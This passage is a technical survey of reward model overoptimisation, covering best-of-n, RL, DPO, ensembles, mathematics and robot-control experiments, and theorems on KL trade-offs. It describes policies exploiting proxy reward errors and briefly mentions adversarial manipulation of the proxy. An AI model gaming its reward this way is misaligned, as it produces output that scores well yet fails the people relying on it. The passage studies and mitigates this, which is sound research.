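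But the argument from normal noise doesn't prove that unfamiliar answers cause the decline. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that noise with a different distribution could also make true reward fall. Suppose true rewards follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model scores every answer correctly except for a random 1%, to which it adds ten points regardless of how familiar they are. The expected true reward of best-of-n rises to about 1.5 at n = 20 and then falls to about 0.9 at n = 300, because one of the boosted answers almost always scores highest.

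Reward model noise that is independent of answer quality can't make best-of-n worse than the base policy on average, because a higher true reward never reduces an answer's chance of winning. If the gold reward falls below the base policy's average, the reward model's errors must be related to answer quality. Both fitted curves fall below that average, but only if we extend them far enough.

The remaining two categories matter less for the results. In causal Goodhart, a feature correlates with quality without causing it. For instance, informative answers may tend to be both longer and better, but making an answer longer does not make it more informative. Gao and colleagues expected this to look much like noise in their data. In adversarial Goodhart, the policy actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that the fitted curves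 might not hold for systems capable of it.

Their interpretation of α and β is the most tentative part of the work. A reader of the forum post doubted that Goodhart effects separate so neatly into terms of a formula. Gao and colleagues replied that some of the noise effect does separate cleanly but agreed that "the rest is a bit blurry". The 2023 conference version discusses only one of the four categories, noise.

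### Updating the reward model during training

If the decline comes from unfamiliar answers, it should help to collect new preferences on the policy's current answers and train a new reward model on them from time to time. Gao and colleagues used the RL curve to estimate by how much. Suppose a developer divides a total distance d into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If every round follows the same curve from its own starting point, it gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). Adding up the k rounds gives

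R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

The last term, βd log k, is the benefit of updating. It offsets part of the decline that β describes but leaves the α term unchanged, so new reward models would reduce the damage from unfamiliar answers without removing the loss from noise.

With the invented RL coefficients, four rounds instead of one would raise the gold reward at d = 4.48 from 1.08 to 2.57. This gain depends on the strong assumptions that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that the distances d add up across rounds. The formula also predicts unlimited gains as the number of rounds k grows, which can't be right, since the RL curve is unreliable at very small distances. Gao and colleagues left testing this prediction to future work.

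### A synthetic truth and one environment

The results show only how the proxies fail relative to the gold reward model. They don't measure how far that model differs from human preference. The forum post suggests that there is also a gap between people's labels and what they want, and that this gap may account for most of the difficulty of specifying the right objective.

Gao and colleagues also warn in the 2023 version that the method gives only a lower bound on overoptimisation. The underestimate probably grows as the proxy approaches the size of the gold reward model. The proxies and the gold model share the GPT-3 architecture, so they may share some errors. The smooth improvement with proxy size could therefore partly reflect growing similarity to the gold model.

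The labels were also cleaner than human ones, because the preferred answer always had the higher gold score, whereas people sometimes disagree or choose the worse answer. The team had tried adding randomness to the labels but found the results noisier. They also used mostly default PPO settings, so a different configuration could give a different RL curve.

All the reported experiments used InstructGPT prompts and GPT-3 models. The paper mentions visually similar results in the WebGPT environment but doesn't report them in detail. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reproduced the main trends with openly available models, but its best-of-n experiments needed 25% of the preference labels to be corrupted to make the overoptimisation easy to see at feasible values of n.

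## Do other experiments show the same rise and fall?

Gao and colleagues saw the true reward rise and then fall, but they used another reward model's score as the true reward. Other researchers have instead used human judges, a language model judge, answer keys and a physics simulator. Most of them also saw a fall, though a few did not, sometimes because they stopped early.

### Human judges

In WebGPT, labellers preferred best-of-64 to the base policy 68% of the time, and RL to the base policy 58% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these win rates correspond to leads of 0.75 and 0.32 points, so RL improved on the base policy less than half as much as best-of-64 did with the same reward model.

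Besides RL's need for tuning and best-of-n's extra computing, Nakano and colleagues suggested two reasons for the gap. The first is that WebGPT searches the live web, so some attempts may find good pages that others miss. With 64 attempts, the model can visit many more websites, and the reward model can then evaluate what each attempt found. The second is that most of the answers labellers compared came from the base policy or from best-of-n, which may have made the reward model harder to overoptimise with best-of-n than with RL. If so, a reward model trained on RL answers might have narrowed the gap.

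RL slightly improved the answers when the model wrote only one, but not when best-of-n selected among several. Nakano and colleagues point out that both methods optimise the same reward model, which is easy to overoptimise, especially with RL. RL also makes a policy's answers less varied, so best-of-n has less to choose from.

The measured gain from RL also depended on how well the base policy was tuned. The team tuned the base policy's sampling temperature and the number of passes over the human demonstrations, and this alone closed much of the gap they had first seen between the base policy and RL. A badly tuned base policy would have made RL look more useful than it was.

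WebGPT's best-of-n tests, which stopped at n = 64, show the rise but not the fall.

Stiennon and colleagues saw human preference fall when they trained PPO policies against an early version of their summarisation reward model. Their appendix includes summaries from one of these policies at a KL of 250, which best-of-n would need about 10^109 samples to reach.

The team trained its final reward models partly on data that exposed the early version's mistakes. This data included about 12,000 comparisons involving summaries from PPO policies optimised against that version. It also included summaries that best-of-n had selected with the early version, at n as high as 512. The team's best-of-n curves up to n = 2,048 therefore mostly describe reward models already trained on heavily optimised summaries. A reward model trained only on ordinary answers might have failed sooner.

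Optimisation also made the automatic measures worse at telling good summaries from bad ones. ROUGE agreed with labellers on about 57% of pairs of summaries from the base policy, but on only about 50% of pairs from the RL policies, which is chance level. The reward models still agreed with labellers on 62% of the RL pairs.

Hilton and Gao's post for OpenAI gives a figure of around 10 nats for RL on summarisation but no curve, so the figure is only a rough guide to where the fall begins.

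### More preference data

Aouad and colleagues studied how the peak depends on the amount of preference data, using a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and training proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The gold model is from the Llama family and the proxies are from Qwen3, so the gold model and proxies probably share fewer errors than those in the 2022 experiment, which were all versions of GPT-3.

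The training prompts were 1,000 real requests from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots. Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote 600 answers to each prompt, forming 300 pairs, and the gold model picked the better answer in each pair. The proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. For the test, the same policy wrote 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, so best-of-n could reach 8.0 nats.

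For each proxy, Aouad and colleagues recorded the highest average gold reward at any n they tried. To see how this peak grows with M, the number of comparisons, they fitted curves of the form a + b·f(M) to the peaks of ten proxies. For five of the ten settings, the table gives each curve's R², the share of the variation between the ten peaks that the curve accounts for.

| Proxy size | Labels | Method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
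|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.6 billion | exact | best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | exact | reweighting | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| 0.6 billion | noisy | best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | noisy | best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | exact | reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The peak clearly grows much more slowly than √M. If it grew like √M, doubling the data from 300,000 comparisons would add 22 times as much gold reward as doubling it from 600. Under the √(log M) curve, the later doubling adds only about 0.7 times as much as the earlier one.

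The evidence for √(log M) over plain log M is much weaker. If we match the two curves at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they differ between those sizes by at most about 4% of the total rise, so ten points can hardly distinguish them. The team's significance tests favoured √(log M) for the two larger proxies with exact labels, but not for the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy.

Aouad and colleagues made the noisy labels by drawing each preference at random from the Bradley–Terry model, which changed 33.6% of the labels. Both curves then fitted less closely, and log M fitted slightly better than √(log M) for the smallest proxy. The team suspects that noisy labels need more data before the predicted pattern shows clearly.

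The design makes the result harder to interpret. The team enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons each. The smallest dataset covers two prompts and the largest covers 1,000, so the curve may reflect the variety of prompts more than the number of comparisons. The smallest dataset also allowed only one training step, while the largest allowed 500. If a proxy's gold reward was still rising at n = 8,192, the largest n tested, the team counted that point as its peak, which would understate the benefit of more data.

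For the rows marked "reweighting", Aouad and colleagues approximated RL without training a policy. They weighted each of the 8,192 answers in proportion to the exponential of its proxy reward times a constant that sets how strongly to optimise. This approximates the tilted policy, the ideal solution to RL with a KL penalty. A trained policy can write answers that are not in the pool, and its training can go wrong. It can also move much further from the original policy, since reweighting 8,192 answers can't produce a KL divergence above 9.0 nats. We therefore can't infer from the close match between the two methods how PPO would behave, and the team leaves trained policies to future work.

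### How large a KL budget can the data support?

Aouad and colleagues also argue that developers should let the KL budget grow with log M. They use a simplified model in which each possible answer's true reward is drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

A dataset of M comparisons mentions at most 2M different answers. About any other answer the policy knows nothing, so it can only expect an average reward from it. Of the answers in the dataset, only a fraction p suits any given prompt, which leaves about 2pM to choose from. Even if the comparisons revealed the best of these, its expected true reward would be at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) above average. A KL budget of K nats sets a separate limit of σ√(2K), so the gain is at most

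σ√(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM)).

Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), more KL cannot raise this ceiling. For example, if one answer in a hundred suits the prompt, 30,000 comparisons give a useful KL budget of 6.4 nats and a ceiling of 3.6σ, while 300,000 comparisons give 8.7 nats and 4.2σ. Ten times as much data therefore raises the useful budget by 2.3 nats, which for best-of-n means about ten times as many samples.

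The team constructed a special dataset to show that a policy can come close to the ceiling. With M comparisons, the dataset covers about √(2M) answers and compares every pair, so 300,000 comparisons cover only 774 answers but rank them completely. The useful budget grows half as fast with this dataset, so ten times as much data justifies only 1.15 more nats. The guaranteed and maximum gains still differ by no more than a factor of about √2 when the dataset and the budget are large.

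The recommendation remains theoretical. The experiments fitted the height of the peak, but not the KL at which it occurs. The model also treats answers outside the dataset as completely unknown, but the proxies ranked answers usefully even though the test prompts were all new. Aouad and colleagues describe p as a stylised measure of how well the data generalise across prompts, and nobody knows its value for a real reward model. The ceiling does not explain the fall either, because it flattens beyond the useful budget. The true reward falls only if the proxy makes mistakes that further optimisation exploits.

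### Ensembles of reward models

In 2023, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested whether combining several reward models could compensate for the mistakes of individual ones. The team trained five copies of a reward model on the same data with different random seeds, which changed the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training examples. They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance.

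Suppose all five models give answer A a score of 2, while four give answer B a score of 1 and the fifth gives it 8. B has the higher average, 2.4 against 2, because of the fifth model's score. Both conservative methods choose A instead. If answers are ranked by their lowest score, A wins by 2 to 1. If half the variance is subtracted from the average, which is the weight that worked best in the study's best-of-n tests, A stays at 2 and B falls to −1.5.

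The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the gold model had 7 billion, and most tests used proxies with 44 million. The team ran best-of-n on 1,000 prompts up to n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats, which took about 700 GPU-hours. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with 25% of the labels corrupted. The gold reward did not fall with either conservative method, but the plain average did overoptimise with the corrupted labels.

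PPO was harder to control. Most of its runs stayed below 150 nats, which is still far more than best-of-n can reach, and the conservative methods reduced the fall in gold reward without eliminating it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented the fall without notably lowering the final gold reward. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times larger, and the final gold reward was significantly lower. A reward model or ensemble that shows no fall under best-of-n up to 8 nats can therefore still show one under RL.

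Even a perfect ranking doesn't guarantee good results from RL. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, but that RL can do better with a less accurate one. Best-of-n uses only the ranking, whereas RL also depends on how far apart the scores are. If a perfect ranker gives nearly the same score to all the answers a policy usually produces, RL has little to learn from.

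### Preference training without a separate reward model

The fall also appears when developers skip the reward model. In Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), they train the policy directly on pairs of answers. For a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B, training raises

β × (log[π(A)/π₀(A)] − log[π(B)/π₀(B)]),

where β again controls how closely the policy stays to the base policy. The policy becomes relatively more likely to write A and less likely to write B. Unlike PPO, DPO doesn't score new answers during training, so it can't search for ones that a reward model overrates.

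*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* nevertheless found the same rise and fall in 2024. The experiments used Reddit summaries, policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and seven values of β. They covered DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. GPT-4 judged how often each policy's summaries were better than those in the dataset.

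With weak KL constraints, the largest policies' win rates peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the training data, then declined as the KL kept growing. The smallest policy overoptimised almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. Penalising long summaries changed the curve but didn't remove the decline, so length can't fully explain it.

The team attributes the fall to an under-constrained training problem, in which many policies can fit the same preferences. This suggests that overoptimisation is a broader consequence of learning from limited preference data. But GPT-4 stood in for human judgement, so some of the measured decline could reflect its biases.

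### Mathematics problems with known answers

With mathematics problems, an answer key can serve as the true reward, which removes the doubts about gold models and judges. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write up to 512 solutions to each problem in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Three small reward models each selected a solution. With all three, accuracy rose with n and then fell. With the best one, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and dropped to 71.5% at n = 512, where the KL divergence from the base policy is at most 5.2 nats.

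The same reward model also failed on two harder tests. Accuracy fell from a peak of 11.5% to 8.5% on MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, and from 17.3% to 1.7% on BigBench-Hard, which tests other kinds of reasoning.

Yu and colleagues suspected that a large n made best-of-n select unusual solutions that the reward model couldn't score reliably. To detect them, they trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical solutions. The network predicts these features well for familiar text and badly for unusual text, so its error can measure how unfamiliar a solution is. The team subtracted a multiple of this error from the proxy reward and selected the solution with the highest result. They also tried selecting the most familiar solution without using the proxy reward.

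| Test | Reward model: peak | Reward model: n = 512 | With penalty: peak | With penalty: n = 512 | Penalty alone: n = 512 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 82.6% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 12.3% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 18.5% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty removed most of the fall on GSM8K, which supports the view that unfamiliar answers cause much of the decline. The team says accuracy improved at every n with the penalty, but their figures show a drop from 82.6% to 81.1%. On the two harder tests, choosing the most familiar solution worked better than any use of the reward model, even though the network had trained only on GSM8K solutions.

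A solution's familiarity may have depended partly on whether it followed instructions. The prompt told the model to give its final answer in a set format. On one problem, the solution that the reward model scored highest among 1,000 was long, wrong and in the wrong format, and the penalty moved it down to 996th place. On another, the penalty moved a correct solution in the right format from 976th place to first. If many of the overrated solutions were in the wrong format, part of the fall in accuracy could come from answers that the grading program couldn't read, though two hand-picked examples can't show how often this happened.

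### Robot control

Best-of-n can also select a robot's movements. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied a simulated robot controlled by π0.5, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. At each decision, π0.5 proposed n short sequences of movements, and a verifier simulated each one and scored it for safety and progress. The robot carried out the best-scoring sequence for five control steps before the process repeated.

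The team gave the verifier one of three deliberate errors. Its object positions were off by about 10 centimetres, or its simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. An accurate version of the simulator supplied the true reward. The tests covered 60 cases, with ten attempts at each.

Over all cases and all three kinds of error combined, best-of-n improved the robot's performance. The share of attempts that completed the task without a safety violation rose from 43.8% at n = 1 to 47.0% at n = 75 with the flawed verifiers, and to 49.8% with a perfect one. Violations fell from 10.3% to 9.1% with the flawed verifiers and to 4.5% with the perfect one.

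Some tasks did show a fall. In one group of tasks that involve avoiding human hands, safe completion with the over-responsive simulator dropped from 82% at n = 30 to 70% at n = 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. In a task where the robot hands over a can of soda, completion fell from 50% at n = 5 to 10% at n = 75. But the team picked these cases because they showed the effect, and the samples are small. The soda task went from five successes out of ten to one out of ten, and a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in seven even if the team hadn't picked the task for showing a fall.

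*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) argues that comparing mean proxy and gold rewards also hides disagreements between the two reward models about the highest-scoring answers, which influence optimisation more than other answers do. The paper therefore compares the two models' whole distributions of scores.

Khattar and colleagues found clearer evidence of overoptimisation in the individual decisions. They counted cases in which the verifier predicted no violation but the chosen movement caused one. To isolate these mistakes, they applied a rule that never selects a movement the verifier predicts will cause a violation. On the same recorded decisions with errors in object positions, the count rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. With more candidates, one was more likely to look safe and productive only because of the verifier's error, and no filter based on the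 verifier's predictions can remove such mistakes.

The robot also moves much further from its base policy than a language model does with a single round of best-of-75. Each selection adds at most 3.3 nats, but an attempt can involve 40 selections, for a total of up to 133 nats.

Selecting less aggressively seemed to help. At n = 75, switching from ordinary best-of-n to soft best-of-n, which picks at random but favours higher scores, raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% with the under-responsive simulator and from 47.8% to 52.2% with the over-responsive one. If these gains are real, ordinary best-of-75 was already optimising too hard, even though it still beat the unoptimised policy. However, the team tried several levels of softness, and each gain is only about 1.5 standard errors if we treat the 600 attempts behind each figure as independent.

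## How close is best-of-n to the best possible trade-off between reward and KL?

Best-of-n selects answers by their proxy reward. Under conditions that hold fairly often, it gains nearly as much proxy reward as any method could at the same KL. Two recent papers reach different conclusions about its effect on the true reward, mainly because they measure success differently.

### The best policy at a given KL

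The ideal solution to RL with a KL penalty of strength β is the tilted policy, which reweights the base policy by the exponential of the reward:

π_β(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the average of e^(r/β) over the base policy's answers and makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the optimum, take logs and solve for the reward:

r(y) = β log Z + β log[π_β(y)/π₀(y)].

Now average this over the answers of any policy π and subtract β × KL(π ‖ π₀). The terms in π₀ cancel, which leaves

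average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀) = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π_β).

Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the tilted policy is the only maximiser.

The same equation solves the problem with a fixed KL budget of K nats. If we choose β so that the tilted policy is K nats from the base policy, any other policy at K nats earns less reward, and the shortfall is β times that policy's KL divergence from the tilted policy. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) used this relation in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* to show that a policy with nearly the best reward at its KL must be nearly the same as the tilted policy.

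With a pass/fail reward, best-of-n is a tilted policy. It multiplies the probability of every passing answer by one factor and that of every failing answer by another, and tilting always has this form when there are only two scores. Best-of-n therefore achieves the highest expected reward possible at its true KL, but not the highest possible at the larger KL that the formula gives.

### The limit when rewards follow a normal distribution

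Suppose the base policy's rewards follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Then log Z = σ²/(2β²). Dropping the last term of the equation above, which can only lower the reward, shows that a policy within K nats of the base policy gains at most

βK + σ²/(2β).

This holds for every positive β, so we can pick the β that makes the limit tightest. That is β = σ/√(2K), and the limit becomes

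gain ≤ σ√(2K).

Aouad and colleagues prove their limit on the gold reward with essentially this argument. The tilted policy reaches the limit exactly, because tilting a normal distribution moves it to the right without changing its width.

Best-of-4 has a KL of 0.636 nats. The largest possible average gain at that KL is 1.13σ, and best-of-4 achieves 1.03σ, or 91% of it. The last column of the table shows the smaller KL at which the tilted policy would match each best-of-n policy's average gain.

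| n | KL (nats) | Gain of best-of-n | Largest possible gain | KL needed for the same gain |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.56σ | 0.62σ | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03σ | 1.13σ | 0.53 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77σ | 1.92σ | 1.56 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.34σ | 2.52σ | 2.75 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24σ | 3.44σ | 5.25 |

The gap comes mostly from the answers with the highest reward. At a KL of 0.636 nats, the tilted policy makes an answer three standard deviations above the mean about 16 times as likely, but best-of-4 can't make any answer more than 4 times as likely. Near the middle of the distribution, the two policies hardly differ.

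Mroueh showed that the √K limit also holds for other rewards whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. He points out that the limit depends on the tails of the base policy's rewards, so no algorithm can exceed it. With heavier tails, larger gains are possible, and best-of-n can fall far short of them. Suppose ordinary answers score between 0 and 1, but one answer in 10,000 scores 100. Best-of-4 returns such an answer about four times in 10,000, so its average score can't be much above 1. A policy that returned such an answer 5% of the time would average more than 5, at a KL of only 0.26 nats. That would be a real improvement if the score of 100 is right, but if the score is wrong, it is better to return these answers rarely, as best-of-n does.

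### Win rate against KL

Average reward is an awkward measure of success because preference data mostly show which answers are better, not by how much. Gui and colleagues therefore use the win rate, the probability that an answer from the optimised policy beats one from the base policy.

Without ties, best-of-n has a win rate of n/(n + 1) against a single answer from the base policy. The comparison uses n + 1 answers from the base policy, n for best-of-n to choose from and one to compare against. Each is equally likely to have the highest reward, and best-of-n loses only if the comparison answer has it. Best-of-4 therefore wins 80% of the time when scored by the reward model that selects its answers.

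To find the highest possible win rate at that KL, note that an answer at quantile u beats a base-policy answer with probability u. The win rate is therefore just the average quantile, and the problem is the same as before with u in place of the reward. The optimum is a policy tilted by e^(cu), where a larger c means stronger optimisation. Since the quantiles of the base policy are uniform, we can work out both quantities:

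win rate = 1 − 1/c + 1/(e^c − 1),

KL = c × (win rate) − log[(e^c − 1)/c].

At a KL of 0.636 nats, the tilted policy has c of about 4.92 and a win rate of 80.4%, which is the best possible and 0.4 percentage points above best-of-4. The two policies are nearly the same, with a KL divergence of only about 0.02 nats between them. Best-of-4 makes the top answer 4 times as likely and the median answer half as likely, while the tilted policy multiplies their probabilities by 4.95 and 0.42.

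Threshold sampling, another sensible method, does worse. It draws answers until one scores high enough. If a fraction w of answers qualify, its KL is log(1/w) and its win rate is 1 − w/2. At a KL of 0.636 nats, it accepts the top 53% of answers and wins only 73.5% of the time, because it treats an answer that barely qualifies the same as the best one.

| n | KL (nats) | Best-of-n | Highest possible | Threshold sampling |
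|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% | 67.6% | 58.8% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% | 80.4% | 73.5% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% | 94.1% | 92.0% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.9% |

Gui and colleagues report that the win rate of best-of-n is less than one percentage point below the optimum at every n, with the largest gap at n = 2. They conclude that best-of-n is "essentially optimal in terms of win rate versus KL divergence".

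Beirami and colleagues note that threshold sampling does better than best-of-n when the two are compared at equal computation. If it accepts the top quarter of answers, it needs four draws on average, like best-of-4, but has a higher win rate, at 87.5%. Its KL divergence is also higher, at 1.39 nats, more than twice that of best-of-4.

Two policies can rank differently by average reward and by win rate. If rewards are normally distributed, the policy tilted by the reward itself has the highest possible average reward at a KL of 0.636 nats, but its win rate is only 78.7%, below that of best-of-4 at the same KL. Some of the tilted policy's KL comes from making outstanding answers much more likely, and these add hardly more to the win rate than very good ones. So RL that perfectly optimised reward with a KL penalty would still fall slightly below the best-of-n curve on a plot of win rate against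 KL.

### How far the theorems reach

Gui and colleagues assume continuous rewards, so no two answers can tie. They also use the same reward to select answers and to decide which answer wins. Their result therefore shows that best-of-n is near-optimal only for the proxy reward, unless the reward model ranks every answer correctly.

Beirami and colleagues allow for repeated answers and prove that the win rate is at most n/(n + 1). The true value is lower by at most (n − 1)/2 times the chance that two draws from the base policy are the same answer. If no answer has a probability above one in a million, the difference at n = 64 is at most about 0.003 percentage points. The difference is large when the best answer is common, because best-of-n and the base policy then often give the same answer and tie. If the top-ranked answer has probability ε, the win rate levels off at 1 − ε/2 as n grows.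 For example, if a model asked for the capital of France writes the top-ranked sentence 60% of the time, the best-of-n win rate can't exceed 70%.

Repetition lowers the best possible win rate for other methods too, so best-of-n can stay close to it. In the example with three answers of probability 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, best-of-4 has a win rate of 71.7%, and the best possible at the same true KL is 72.4%. The two policies differ more than their win rates do. Best-of-4 returns the worst answer 0.8% of the time and the best one 34% of the time, while the optimal policy returns them 4% and 41% of the time. Beirami and colleagues plotted this example and found that the trade-off curves for best-of-n and the optimal policy were very close.

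Yang and colleagues proved a different kind of result, about average reward for very long answers. They make two strong assumptions: the model draws every token independently from the same distribution, and the reward is a sum of scores for single tokens. They compare the tilted policy, given a KL budget of Δ nats that grows in proportion to answer length, with best-of-n at n = e^Δ. As answers get longer, the two expected rewards become equal, and from this they conclude that the two policies are close. In a small example with three possible tokens, ten-token answers and n of about 3, the average mix of tokens was already very similar under the two policies.

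In a real language model, each token depends on the earlier text, and a reward model rarely scores an answer token by token. Balasundaram and Rameshwar study the case where tokens depend on earlier ones. They measure how close the two policies are by dividing the KL between them by the length of the answer. This ratio can approach zero as answers get longer, even if the total KL keeps growing slowly.

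Mroueh bounds the distance between best-of-n and the tilted policy for finite n and any bounded reward. The bound contains a factor of 1/√n, but also a factor that grows exponentially with the strength of the tilt, and a larger budget requires a stronger tilt. For uniform rewards and n = 4, the bound only guarantees that best-of-n is within about 360,000 nats of the tilted policy with a budget of log 4, while the actual distance is 0.42 nats. Direct calculations of win rates are more useful evidence at ordinary values of n.

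### What a gap below the best-of-n curve means

No policy can beat best-of-n by much on proxy win rate at the same KL, so the best-of-n curve is close to a ceiling for RL as well. Suppose an RL policy is 3.17 nats from the base policy and wins 80% of the time under the reward model it was optimising. A policy can win that often at 0.62 nats, so at least 2.5 nats went into changes that did not raise the win rate.

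Such changes are easy to make by accident. Suppose the base policy can phrase an answer in 20 equally likely ways, all with the same score. If RL trains the policy to always use one of them, the KL rises by log 20, or 3.0 nats, with no gain in reward. Best-of-n leaves the 20 phrasings equally likely. Gao and colleagues' RL runs, which used far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, fit this pattern.

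RL can also distribute its KL badly between prompts. Best-of-n has the same KL on every prompt, and this even distribution maximises the average win rate for a given average KL. If RL left half the prompts unchanged and moved 1.27 nats on the other half, its average KL would be 0.636 nats, the same as best-of-4. Even if its policy were optimal for its KL on each prompt, it would win only 69.8% of the time, against 80% for best-of-4.

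Even perfect RL on the raw reward can fall a point or two below the curve, so a shortfall of that size is not evidence of waste. If the rewards have a heavy tail, RL may lie well above best-of-n on a plot of average reward. These comparisons don't show which policy people would prefer, because the ceiling applies to whichever reward the policy optimises.

### When the reward model is wrong

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) study how high an average true reward best-of-n can achieve when it selects answers with an imperfect reward model. They assume that the proxy and true rewards both lie between 0 and R, and measure the reward model's error by ε, the root-mean-square difference between the two rewards on answers sampled from the base policy.

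They compare best-of-n with some good policy π\*. How hard π\* is to match depends on its coverage C, which is the average of π\*(y)/π₀(y) over answers y drawn from π\*, where π₀ is the base policy. If π₀ passes a test 10% of the time and π\* always passes, with the same mix of passing answers as π₀, then C is 10.

Because best-of-n can make an answer up to n times as likely, the mean squared error on the selected answers can be up to n times what it is on ordinary ones, and the average error up to ε√n. Huang and colleagues proved that, up to a constant factor, the true reward of best-of-n falls short of that of π\* by at most

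R × C × log(R/ε)/n + ε√n,

provided n is somewhat larger than C. The first term shrinks as more draws make it likelier that the batch contains a good answer. The second grows as selection finds more of the reward model's mistakes.

Best-of-n can greatly reduce true reward even when the reward model's average error is small. Suppose 99% of answers have a true reward of about 0.5 and the reward model scores them correctly. The other 1% have a true reward of 0, but the reward model scores them just above all the rest. The reward model's root-mean-square error is only about 0.05, but best-of-100 returns one of the bad answers 63% of the time. Its average true reward is 0.18, compared with 0.50 for the base policy.

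With the best choice of n, the guaranteed shortfall is proportional to ε^(2/3), ignoring logarithms. Huang and colleagues constructed cases in which best-of-n does no better than this for any n. They also proved that no method can guarantee a shortfall smaller than about ε√C/4. In the cases they constructed, cutting the reward model's error by a factor of 1,000 would therefore reduce best-of-n's shortfall by a factor of only about 100, while an ideal method could reduce it by a factor of 1,000.

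Best-of-n does better if π\* never makes any answer more than a fixed number of times as likely as the base policy does. With a well-chosen n, it then matches the ideal rate up to a logarithmic factor. The pass/fail example meets this condition, since a policy that always passes makes each passing answer exactly ten times as likely. The condition is much harder to meet when quality varies continuously and answers are long.

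Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, is designed to sample from a policy that reweights each answer by (r − λ)/β, or by zero if its score r is below λ. Above λ, the weight rises linearly with the reward instead of exponentially. The algorithm first draws N answers to find the λ that makes the average weight equal to 1. It then draws a second batch, accepts each answer with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one accepted. With the right β, this achieves the ideal rate. For any fixed β, the guarantee holds however large N becomes, because N now controls only the amount of computation, while β controls how hard the algorithm optimises.

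The tilted policy lacks this protection. Huang and colleagues note that it can miss the ideal rate for every choice of β, so the best policy for the proxy reward may not be good for the true reward.

They also tested best-of-n and InferenceTimePessimism on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With the OASST reward model, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while the accuracy of InferenceTimePessimism kept rising or levelled off. But the ideal β depends on the reward model's error and on the coverage, which a developer usually doesn't know, so β still has to be tuned.

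### A more favourable verdict from win rates

Adam Block, who co-wrote that paper, came to a different conclusion a year later in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026). He and Sriraman argue that average true reward may mean little when all anyone observes is which of two answers people prefer. They instead judge policies by their true win rate against the base policy. They also measure the reward model's error by comparing pairs, as the share of pairs of ordinary answers it misorders, with a mismatch over a tie counted as half an error.

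A reward model can do well on one of the two measures of error and badly on the other. If it doubles every true reward, it ranks all answers correctly, but its squared error may be huge. If many answers are almost equally good, tiny random errors in their scores can scramble their order while leaving the squared error close to zero. So neither paper's assumption implies the other's.

Sriraman and Block also replace the coverage with a measure of how much of π\*'s probability lies above M times the base policy's. If this excess is small for some M, roughly M draws are enough to imitate π\* closely. They show that the win rate of best-of-n is lower than that of π\* by at most about n × e × log(1/e), plus the excess at M = n/log(1/e), where e is the pairwise error. They also prove that, for some reward functions, no method that works by sampling and scoring can improve on this by more than a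 logarithmic factor, so best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to optimal. That proof assumes that no single answer has positive probability under the base policy.

The cases that Huang and colleagues built against best-of-n rely on rare answers with unusually large rewards, which can dominate an average. These cases are much weaker when performance is measured by win rate, because an excellent answer counts as a single win, the same as an answer only slightly better than the one it is compared with.

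The choice between the two verdicts therefore depends partly on what matters. A win rate understates the harm if one disastrous answer outweighs many small improvements, but averaging true rewards makes little sense if their numerical values are just a by-product of fitting preferences. Experiments that plot the mean score of a gold reward model are in the setting of Huang and colleagues, whether or not that setting is appropriate in practice.

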